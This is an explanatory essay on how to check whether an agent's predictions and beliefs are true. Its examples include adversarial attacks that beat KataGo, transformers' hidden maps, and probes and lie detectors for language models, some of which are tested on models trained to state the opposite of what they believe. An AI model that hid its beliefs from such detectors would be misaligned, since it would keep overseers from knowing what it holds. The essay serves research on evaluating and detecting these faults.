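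The adversary played poorly and lost to human amateurs, but it had found positions that KataGo misjudged. People had used KataGo to play and analyse games since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

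An average over ordinary games can easily hide a fault like this. If such a ring appeared in one position in 100,000 and KataGo's estimate was completely wrong there, its average squared error would rise by only 0.00001.

Letting KataGo search further ahead reduced its losses but didn't prevent them. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move (without the ban on passing), and 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million. By the formula above, the second figure could be from about 60% to 84%, so the adversary's win rate did fall, but by an uncertain amount.

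### What later defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary then won less often, and it lost all 50 games against one later version. After further training against KataGo's new networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

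In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on attack positions, which had by then continued for longer. The second was to train KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The third was to use a different type of neural network, a *vision transformer*, in case the weakness came from the original design.

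| Defence | Positions examined per move | Win rate of a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 network) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
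| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks used some version of the ring except the one in the first row, which led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, which mattered little to a human defender but a lot to KataGo.

The defences did help. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, and the attack that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources. But *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the protection didn't extend to adversaries KataGo had not played. These results apply to networks from 2024 or earlier.

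An agent could at least keep track of where it has little experience. Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Agents*, propose that an agent learn extra GVFs about its own learning, covering how often it has visited a state, how large its errors there tend to be and how much the signal varies. In their example, a robot in a three-by-three grid predicts the colour of the wall in each direction and mostly moves up and left. It has plenty of experience in the upper left corner, and it can trust its prediction for the left wall there because its errors are small. The upper wall keeps changing colour, so its errors for that wall stay large however often it visits.

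A large error doesn't prove that the upper prediction is false, since even the correct average would often miss individual outcomes. The visit counts also depend on the agent recognising that a situation is new. The small grid has a separate entry for each square, but Go has far too many positions for that. If the agent counted the ring as an ordinary group of stones, the count wouldn't show that the position was new.

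### Checking a general value function

The wall question ends after one step, but many GVFs predict a signal over a long period, so the checker has to record what follows. The usual measure is the *empirical return error*. The checker stores a run of later signals, calculates the return from them and subtracts the prediction:

$$\tilde G_t - v(s_t), \qquad \tilde G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{b}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{k}\gamma_{t+j}\Big)\,C_{t+k+1}$$

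The sum differs from the true return only in that it stops after $b+1$ signals. With a constant discount of 0.99, the first 100 signals carry only 63% of the total weight, but the first 500 carry more than 99%. Unlike the Bellman error, this measure doesn't use the agent's own next prediction.

A predictor's average error on held-out data depends on where the agent has been. Suppose one predictor is exactly right in the first of two rooms and off by 2 in the second, while another is off by 1 in both. If the agent spends 90% of its time in the first room, their average errors are 0.2 and 1. If it spends 90% of its time in the second, they are 1.8 and 1, so the ranking reverses although neither predictor has changed. Kearney and colleagues compare this to gerrymandering, because the choice of states to record determines which errors count. A robot has far too many possible states to record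 them all.

### Predictors that only copy

Kearney and colleagues also show that a predictor can have a low return error without predicting anything. In their thought experiment, the signal is a *square pulse*, which jumps from 0 to 1, stays there and then drops back. The discount is 0.3, so the GVF depends mostly on the next few steps. A good prediction should rise before the pulse starts and fall before it ends. One of their two predictors does this imperfectly, while the other outputs the signal's previous value. The copying predictor always reacts too late, but it has the lower error. If the signal represented a collision, this predictor would report each collision only after it had happened.

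The same thing happened with data from a real robot arm. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski trained two predictors of the arm's elbow angle while a person controlled the arm. The discount was 0.99, which corresponds to about 2.5 seconds of movement. The predictors used the same learning method and settings and differed only in how they represented the agent's observations. One predictor's output rose and fell ahead of the elbow angle. The other's output followed the angle, yet that predictor had a lower return error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. Engineers use such predictions to help control artificial limbs, where a late prediction is of little use.

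### Building on a bad prediction

Kearney and colleagues then tested what happens when an agent builds further predictions on a prediction that copies. They put the agent in a square pen in the video game Minecraft, with sides 30 blocks long. The agent saw 100 randomly chosen pixels of its view and sensed whether it was touching something. It learned to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. From that prediction, it learned to predict whether it would touch something if it turned left or right before reaching out. These predictions are the lowest layers of the scheme Ring imagined.

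The researchers gave two agents the same questions but different features for answering the first, which was to predict touch. One agent used many features derived from the observations. The other used a single feature that was always on, so it stored only one number for the whole pen. That number rose while the agent was touching a wall and fell afterwards, so this predictor could only copy the touch sensor.

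The agents were learning about actions that they often weren't taking, which rules out a simple comparison with the recorded return. Kearney and colleagues instead used RUPEE (Recent Unsigned Projected Error Estimate), a running estimate of the *projected* Bellman error, which is the part of the Bellman error that the agent's own features can represent. At each step,

$$\overline{\delta e} \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\overline{\delta e} + \beta\,\delta e, \qquad \text{RUPEE} \leftarrow \sqrt{\big|\hat h^{\top}\,\overline{\delta e}\big|}$$

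where $\delta$ is the TD error, $e$ records which features were recently active, $\beta$ sets how fast old errors fade from the average, and $\hat h$ is a second set of weights that estimates the TD error from the features.

In 30 trials of 250,000 steps, the copying predictor accumulated less error on average than the one that anticipated. The formula helps explain why. A predictor with one constant feature can represent only the average of its TD errors. Once its stored number settles where positive and negative errors cancel, its projected error is close to zero, even if the number is wrong almost everywhere.

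In the second layer, all the left and right predictions had features good enough for the task, but those that learned from the copying predictor had a false target. Kearney and colleagues looked at 150 occasions on which an agent walked up to a wall and turned left, which puts the wall on its right. When the predictions were based on the copying predictor, the one for the right side rose before the agent had turned, and the one for the left side indicated a wall there even as the agent turned away from it. Predictions based on the better touch predictor matched the real layout more closely.

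RUPEE was only slightly higher for the failed predictions. Kearney and colleagues could see the failure because the pen was simple enough for them to work out the right answers. In effect they consulted an oracle, which nobody could do in most environments of interest.

### Looking at the features

Their remedy is to examine how the agent learns as well as how large its errors are. Each feature $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which determines how much it contributes to the prediction, and a *step size* $\alpha_i$, which determines how far each error changes that weight. They let the agent adjust its step sizes with a method that they extended to this kind of learning. If successive errors keep pushing a weight in the same direction, the step size grows, since one larger change would have been more efficient. If the pushes overshoot, it shrinks. A relevant feature should therefore end up with a large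 weight and a small step size, and they score it by

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_i}\,|w_i|$$

Step sizes alone were enough to identify the failed predictions for left and right, because their step sizes stayed at about 0.25 while those for the successful predictions shrank as the agent learned. But step sizes could not distinguish the two original touch predictors, because both had stabilized. The combined score did distinguish them, since the single constant feature had only a small weight.

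This result is promising, but it comes from one simple environment and a predictor the researchers designed to fail. The score also depends on units, because if a feature's values are halved, its weight must double to give the same prediction. Some questions have a constant answer, and for those the agent needs only a single constant feature. A high score suggests that the agent has found stable features that matter to its prediction. The score doesn't compare the prediction with anything outside the agent, so it can't replace a check against data.

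### Would a better loss or a longer horizon help?

Someone who trusts accuracy can reply, with some justification, that these examples used the wrong measure. The true values have the lowest expected squared return error, so a copying predictor can be expected to beat only another predictor that is also wrong. The examples therefore show that when two predictions are both false, the one with the lower average error may be less useful.

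A numerical version of the square pulse shows how far changing the measure can help. Suppose a signal is repeatedly on for 10 steps and then off for 90. One predictor copies the latest signal. The other anticipates the pulse's shape perfectly but is 0.2 too high at every step. The table gives average squared errors, with returns scaled between 0 and 1.

| Predictor | Discount of 0.3 | Discount of 0.9 |
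|---|---|---|
| Copies the latest signal | 0.022 | 0.069 |
| Anticipates, but is always 0.2 too high | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The copying predictor wins at the short horizon because it is right during the long stretches when nothing changes. It loses at the longer horizon, where it is wrong more of the time. But lengthening the horizon doesn't always help, since copying still won on the robot arm with a discount of 0.99. The elbow probably often moves little in 2.5 seconds, so its present angle is a good guess at its average angle over that period. A longer horizon also changes what is being predicted, and an agent that needs to know whether it will hit something on the next step can't use a forecast for the next minute.

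Separating calibration from refinement works better in this example. The anticipating predictor's error is entirely in calibration, and subtracting 0.2 makes it perfect. Even the best relabelling of the copying predictor's two answers would leave about 90% of its error at the shorter horizon. Real errors are rarely so regular, though, and subtraction can't repair a predictor that anticipates some pulses and misses others.

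Another option is to score predictions only at the moments that matter. On the step just before the pulse, the copying predictor's squared error is 1 and the other predictor's is 0.04. The Minecraft pen has the same imbalance. An agent in it can face in four directions from each of 900 squares, and a wall is directly in front in only about 3% of these combinations. If the agent visited them all equally, a predictor that always answered "no wall" would have an average squared error of 0.03. In a test with equal numbers of walls and empty spaces, its error would be 0.5. Selecting moments this way improves the test, but somebody first has to decide which moments matter, which depends on what the agent will use the prediction for.

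### Is a reliable prediction knowledge?

On a traditional account, knowledge is a belief that is both true and justified, where the justification rules out lucky guesses. Kearney and Pilarski use the robot arm to argue that a prediction's record of accuracy is not enough to justify it. They adapt a well-known example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a man driving through a district full of fake barn fronts happens to look at the only real barn and correctly believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is a reliable guide to barns in the country as a whole but not in this district, so whether his belief counts as reliable depends on which area one considers.

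Accuracy on a single step shows almost nothing about a general value function (GVF), because even a predictor that outputs random numbers can be exactly right once. Testing every possible state is not feasible. The error can be measured on any set of states between these extremes, but Kearney and Pilarski argue that nothing in the world makes one such set the right one for deciding what is true.

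The choice of states is less arbitrary once someone has a use for the prediction. If a robot will work in one warehouse, its owner needs to know its record there, at least until the warehouse changes. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was a good guide to its games with ordinary opponents. But an adversary chooses the positions, and no record from before the adversary existed could have been a fair sample of them. The argument also concerns justification more than truth. In a given state, a GVF has one ideal value, and how close an estimate comes to it doesn't depend on which other states the checker includes in the average.

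## When the checks disagree, which should be believed?

An agent can pass one check and fail another on the same subject. None of the three checks always deserves more trust than the others, so whoever runs them has to work out why the results differ. Often the checks covered different situations or tested different things, and sometimes one of them was faulty. A further test can usually show which explanation is right.

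### Legal turns and an impossible map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains one of the clearest cases of an agent that does well on held-out data and badly against an oracle. The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on Manhattan routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Each route listed the starting intersection, the destination and the directions to take, such as north or southwest. The networks learned to predict the next direction and never received a map.

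The researchers had generated the routes from a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, so the map could serve as an oracle. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from nearly shortest ones, and a third from 91 million random walks. On held-out routes, almost every direction that the networks ranked first was legal, meaning that a street led that way. When the first network produced whole routes for new pairs of start and destination, 97% were the shortest possible.

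Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treat different routes to the same place alike. If two taxis with the same destination reach the same intersection by different routes, the same continuations are legal for both. A continuation counted as accepted if the network gave each of its directions a probability above 0.01. A network passed on a pair of routes if the researchers found no continuation that it accepted after one route but not the other. They also compared routes to different places, where some continuations are legal from only one of them.

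| Routes used for training | Legal next directions | Same place treated alike | Real differences between places that the network detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Nearly shortest | almost 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 50% | almost 100% |

The test of two routes to one place compares the network's answers with each other, as a consistency check does. But the checker needs the map to know that the routes end at the same place.

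To see what kind of city the answers described, the researchers took 6,400 journeys from the random-walk network and had an algorithm draw the streets they required, using real streets wherever possible. The map still had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Random errors don't explain this, because the algorithm drew a map much closer to the real one when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate.

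The faults mattered once the taxi had to leave its planned route. When the researchers replaced 1% of the directions with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network was much more robust, and 74% of its routes were valid even with 75% of the directions replaced.

The check on the next direction missed all this because it is too easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions. Two different boards can also allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a move is legal on only one of them.

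When an agent passes a check against data but fails one against an oracle, a good next step is to collect harder data, with longer sequences and situations that the first records left out. The researchers also did this for the board game Othello. Two existing networks did about equally well on next-move tests, but the one trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced it off its usual lines of play, while the one trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly.

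### A good map used badly

The reconstructed map reflects both the information the network stores and how the network uses it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) separated the two in *World Modeling in Transformers* by examining the random-walk network's internal values. For each intersection, they averaged these values over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which left a pattern specific to that intersection. On held-out rides, these patterns identified the taxi's current position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

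A pattern that researchers can read may not affect what the network does. To test this, the researchers "teleported" the taxi by removing the pattern for its real position and adding the pattern for another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and adding patterns for random intersections worked only 8% of the time. The network also stored much of the street layout. When the researchers inserted an intersection's pattern and a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets.

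The network's journeys implied an impossible city because it sometimes confused one intersection with another. It packs the patterns for thousands of intersections into a small part of its internal values, so they overlap. In the journeys used to reconstruct the map, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Late in a long journey that was still far from its destination, the pattern for the taxi's true position weakened. The pattern for another intersection could then dominate, and the network gave directions that were legal there but not where the taxi was. The confusion was often harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns.

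The test with two routes to one place has a similar weakness, because its result depends on how hard the rest of the journey is as well as on whether the network recognises the place. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the network's internal values gave the correct shared intersection after both routes, yet 94 of those pairs had failed the test. Moving the destination farther away cut the score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the position could still be read from the internal values in 99.8% of cases.

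This is strong evidence that the random-walk network has a good map, but it doesn't overturn all of the earlier finding. When Beckmann and colleagues continually reinforced the pattern for the correct position, the share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but the two-route score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. Their defence also applies to only one of the three networks. In the other two, trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes, they could read the position reliably for only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections.

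A passenger who needs directions can rely on the detour results whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters to someone who wants to repair the network, because a network with no map needs different training from one that loses track of its position on long journeys. More varied routes seem to help most with the map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training on several future directions at once, rather than only the next one, also improved the two-route score. An additional method improved the score further and made the network more robust to detours.

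### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Two checks can also disagree because they test different beliefs. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated planets orbiting stars in 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On held-out systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between a planet and its star as

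$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

The network had never had to predict a force, so the researchers trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits. With so few examples, it had to rely on what it had already learned to predict the rest, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. After similar training on 10,000 solar systems, the researchers searched for formulas that matched its predictions in five separate samples. They found five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three of the five left out distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

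This kind of search returns a formula even when the predictions follow no law, so the five formulas are better evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law than that it had learned five other laws.

The researchers took networks that had already learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further to reconstruct the whole board. When a network got the board wrong, its board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. This hints that such networks learn only enough about the board to tell which moves are legal, which was all their original training required.

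The predicted orbits can still be true despite this. Johannes Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with forces, and Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that a network could do the same. They blamed part of the original failure on how the network received positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours. They supplied ordinary numbers instead, with some noise added during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use. The table shows how well a probe could read two kinds of information from the network's internal values, where 1 is perfect.

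| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network given 100 positions worked more like Kepler, and the one given two worked more like Newton. The 100-position network also predicted later positions more accurately, so anyone who chose between them by held-out error would pick the one with the worse representation of force. Liu and colleagues used a simpler problem than the original, with a single planet and a star whose mass never changed. Also, a successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the force it represents.

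The choice between the data and the oracle here depends on which belief matters. Someone who only needs to know where these planets will be next month can rely on the held-out data, but predicting the path of a planet near two stars requires something closer to Newton's law, because that path isn't an ellipse. The obvious next test is to try both networks on such cases. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian one will do better in unfamiliar situations.

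### When a probe contradicts itself

Sometimes the beliefs that a probe reads from a model match an answer key but contradict each other. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the two authors' earlier test of probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to tell from a language model's internal values whether a sentence was true. The probes were very accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the original test sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, when guessing would give about 50%. The probes did this badly even after some training on other negated sentences.

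A probe could produce such a result by ignoring the word "not". If it classifies 80% of the plain sentences correctly, it will classify only 20% of their negations correctly, which makes 50% for the two sets together. It will also call both "Paris is the capital of France" and its negation true, which a consistency check would catch without an answer key.

The model might have contradictory beliefs, or the probe might have misread it. Herrmann and Levinstein think the probe misread it by detecting some property that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. A third possibility is that the model's internal pattern for truth differs between positive and negative sentences. They cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which this seemed to happen with sentences about cities. Such a model could have consistent beliefs, and any probe that looks for a single pattern could still fail on it.

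We can test whether contradictions come from the model or from the method used to read its beliefs by changing the method and leaving the model alone. If a probe trained on more varied sentences removes the contradictions, the first probe caused them. If several different methods find the same contradictions, and the model also acts on them, the model's beliefs are probably inconsistent. We can also ask the model directly, though its answers may not match what it holds internally.

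More recent tests give further reason to suspect the probe first. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. A probe that fails on this test but succeeds on others may have been detecting the role-play rather than the falsehood.

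*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The models' written reasoning confirmed their hidden beliefs. Every detector based on internal values or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5, but partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

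### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a language model works enough like a belief to be called one. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs read from the model are mostly true on questions that it should be able to answer |
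| Coherence | They roughly obey logic or the rules of probability, stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "A and B" |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading them works across different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the representation in working out what to say |

Accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth, because a checker can measure it only on settled questions. On those questions, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being accepted by scientists or being easy to verify online. A probe could detect one of these instead and still get a perfect score. Its readings would then mislead people on disputed questions, where they would most like to know what the model believes.

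Coherence can be tested on disputed questions, but it rules out too little. A forecast made without any knowledge can obey every rule of probability, and a probe that detected what is true in some imaginary world would give perfectly coherent readings. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe developed by Burns and colleagues, which looked for coherence instead of matching an answer key, was also fragile.

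A representation can meet both standards without being the model's own belief. For example, a representation of what most people in the West believe would be roughly coherent, and accurate on settled facts. This is one reason for the standard of use. To test it, researchers can alter the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the belief had changed. Marks and Tegmark switched patterns for "true" and "false" and measured the effect on a model's answers. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same kind of test by changing the represented position of a taxi.

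Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on questions that the model should clearly be able to answer. If they required it on every question, a reading would count as a belief only when it was true, and no one could discover that a model has false beliefs. Similarly, someone learning an unknown language starts by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, and can later discover that they are wrong about economics. A probe must therefore pass on easy questions before it can be used to test the model on harder ones.

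This works less well for a model whose training data were mostly false, since its beliefs might be wrong even on easy questions. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness given the data might be a better standard in such cases, but it is much harder to measure than truth. Uniformity is also partly a matter of convenience. A model could track truth differently in every subject and still have something like beliefs, but nobody would have a practical way to read them.

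### When the oracle and the data conflict

If an oracle and held-out data disagree about the same belief, either the oracle is wrong, as the audited answer keys were on many questions, or the data don't represent the relevant situations. Suppose the simulated building is a copy of a real one. The agent believes it has a 0.7 chance of meeting a wall from its position, but the simulator gives a probability of 0.5. In 120 recorded steps from that position in the real building, the agent meets a wall 84 times, or 70% of the time. The 95% range is about 0.62 to 0.78, so the data support the agent's belief, and chance is unlikely to explain their disagreement with the simulator.

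Splitting the data helps to locate the fault. Suppose spots near the lifts and spots near the offices look identical to the agent, and the simulator treats the two kinds as equally common. Here are two records that could give the same total.

| Kind of spot | Simulator's probability of a wall | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the lifts | 0.8 | 80 of 100 (0.80) | 57 of 60 (0.95) |
| Near the offices | 0.2 | 4 of 20 (0.20) | 27 of 60 (0.45) |
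| Overall | 0.5 | 84 of 120 (0.70) | 84 of 120 (0.70) |

In record 1, the simulator is accurate for each kind of spot, and the conflict comes entirely from the proportions of the two kinds. Either the person recording the steps went to the lifts too often, or the simulator's equal proportions are wrong. To find out which, the checker can record new steps at moments chosen at random from the agent's normal work. If most of those are also near the lifts, the belief of 0.7 is right for this agent.

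In record 2, the mixture matches the simulator's assumption, but the agent meets more walls than predicted at both kinds of spot. More steps of the same kind would probably give the same result, so the simulator is now the most likely cause. The touch sensor could also be the cause, since it would produce the same pattern if it registered open doors as walls. Inspecting a few of the spots in person would show which is at fault.

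An answer key usually gives a definite answer instead of a probability, which makes conflicts easier to resolve. If the key lists a door as locked and the robot opens it, that one outcome, if well recorded, shows that the key is wrong about that door at that time. If there is no such outcome, experts can answer a random sample of the questions again without seeing the key. The sample should include questions on which the agent and the key agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss every mistake they share.

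### A cheap check on everything and an oracle on a sample

A checker can often combine a quick check with a reliable one instead of choosing between them. For example, an AI judge can score thousands of an agent's answers, perhaps too generously, while experts may have time to score only a few hundred. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use the experts' scores to correct the judge's.

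Call the cheap score the *proxy*. The method takes the average proxy score on a large set of $N$ questions. It then subtracts the average amount by which the proxy exceeded the oracle on a small random sample of $n$ questions:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - Y_j)$$

Here $f$ is the proxy's score for an answer and $Y$ is the oracle's, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Suppose an AI judge (the proxy) marks 85% of an agent's answers to 10,000 questions as right. The judge and experts (the oracle) both mark the answers to another 200 questions, drawn at random from the same source, and the experts' scores average 0.05 lower than the judge's. The corrected accuracy is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80.

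The 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the proxy's scores and $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the gap between proxy and oracle. With 10,000 questions the second term is tiny, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from how much the gap varies across the 200. An average gap of 0.05 means that the judge gave 10 more correct marks than the experts did, which could happen in several ways.

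| Judge right, experts wrong | Judge wrong, experts right | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | ±0.031 |
| 20 | 10 | ±0.054 |
| 30 | 20 | ±0.069 |

(The column headings refer to the marks given, so the first counts answers that the judge marked as right and the experts marked as wrong.)

The corrected accuracy is 0.80 in every row. Using the experts' 200 scores alone would give a margin of about ±0.055. Adding the judge's scores therefore narrows the margin a lot in the first row, hardly narrows it in the second, and widens it in the third. Using the judge alone would give an incorrect estimate of 0.85, with a margin of only ±0.007.

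Asking the judge about more questions barely reduces the margin. In the first row, increasing the questions from 10,000 to a million would reduce it only from 0.031 to 0.030, while increasing the expert scores from 200 to 800 would reduce it to 0.017.

The method makes no assumption about how good the proxy is. Even a consistency check could serve as the proxy, for instance by marking an answer right if the agent repeats it when someone rewords the question. If consistency turned out to be a poor guide to accuracy, the margin would be wide but still valid. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), an independent comparison, confirmed that the method's error rates and ranges were valid. An earlier correction method gave reliable results only under very strong assumptions, such as that the prediction model was already exactly right.

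The basic version assumes that both sets of questions come from the same source and that nobody tuned the proxy on the questions used to correct it. If the experts scored only the answers that looked doubtful, the average gap on those answers would be the wrong correction for the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues provide versions for some cases where the two sets differ in known ways.

The method also assumes the oracle's scores are correct, so the margin leaves out the oracle's mistakes. If the questions are yes-or-no claims and the experts are wrong about 5% of them, independently of the agent, the earlier formula for an imperfect oracle corrects 0.80 to (0.80 − 0.05)/0.90, or about 0.83. The correction is also an average across all the questions. If 5% of them are about medicine, only about 10 of the experts' 200 scores will be for medical answers, which is too few to show whether the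 judge is much too generous on that subject.

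## Does a check still inform once the agent has been trained to pass it?

Passing any of the three checks is evidence that an agent's beliefs are true only if an agent with false beliefs would be less likely to pass. Training can teach an agent to pass regardless of what it believes. Similarly, experts' marks can correct an AI judge's scores only if nobody has tuned the judge on the questions the experts marked.

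Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose a checker thinks an agent's belief is as likely to be true as false. If true beliefs pass 90% of the time and false ones 10%, a pass raises the chance that the belief is true from 50% to 90%. If training makes false beliefs pass 90% of the time too, a pass leaves the chance at 50%.

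For example, someone could train the agent in the simulated building until its probabilities for wall, open floor and door always add up to 1. It might end up with the true values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would satisfy the training equally well. After this training, passing the check is weaker evidence that the probabilities are true, but failing it would still prove that at least one of them is wrong.

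Choosing between agents has a similar effect. If a developer builds 100 agents and keeps the one that does best on a check, that agent's result will partly reflect luck.

### Searching for a consistent probe

Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, is a method of training a probe on consistency alone. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, developed it because a language model may write something false even when its internal values contain the right answer. It works as follows:

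1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Call the two texts $x^+$ and $x^-$.
2. Run the language model on both texts and record its internal values at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average values of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes much of the difference that comes from the last word itself.
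4. Train a probe to turn each text's values into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. The training minimises the average over all questions of
$$\big(p(x^+)+p(x^-)-1\big)^2+\min\big(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\big)^2$$
5. Average $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The first part of the loss penalises breaking the rule for a claim and its negation. A probe could satisfy that rule by always giving 0.5, so the second part penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 1 and 0 give a loss of zero.

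Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions, including whether film reviews were positive. Averaged over five language models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options were equally common, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers was right 83.7% of the time. When the prompt began with a series of wrong answers, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%.

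A probe that gets every answer backwards can have the same loss as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues therefore scored the probe's answers both ways and reported the higher accuracy, so they used the answer key a little. With 400 test questions, a probe that guessed at random would score about 52% on average by this method.

### Any yes-or-no feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is only one of many things that satisfy the CCS loss. Take any feature $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If the probe gives $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$, the loss is

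$$\big(h+(1-h)-1\big)^2+\min(h,\,1-h)^2=0$$

The first part of the loss cancels, and the second is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is 0. Burns and colleagues used about 600 training questions from most of their datasets. There are more than $10^{180}$ ways to divide 600 questions into "yes" and "no", and all of them have zero loss.

This proves that such probes are possible, but not that CCS will find them. The probe can use only a weighted sum of the model's internal values, which may not be enough to represent most of these features. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on film reviews with added distractions, using the language model Chinchilla. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance level. Many of the probes instead predicted perfectly which word had been added.

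In a more realistic version, each prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have represented her beliefs, since they could have got the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the text.

Another experiment avoided this problem by not stating Alice's opinion. The prompt showed her classifying texts by topic and deliberately misclassifying those about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers she would have given, though they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

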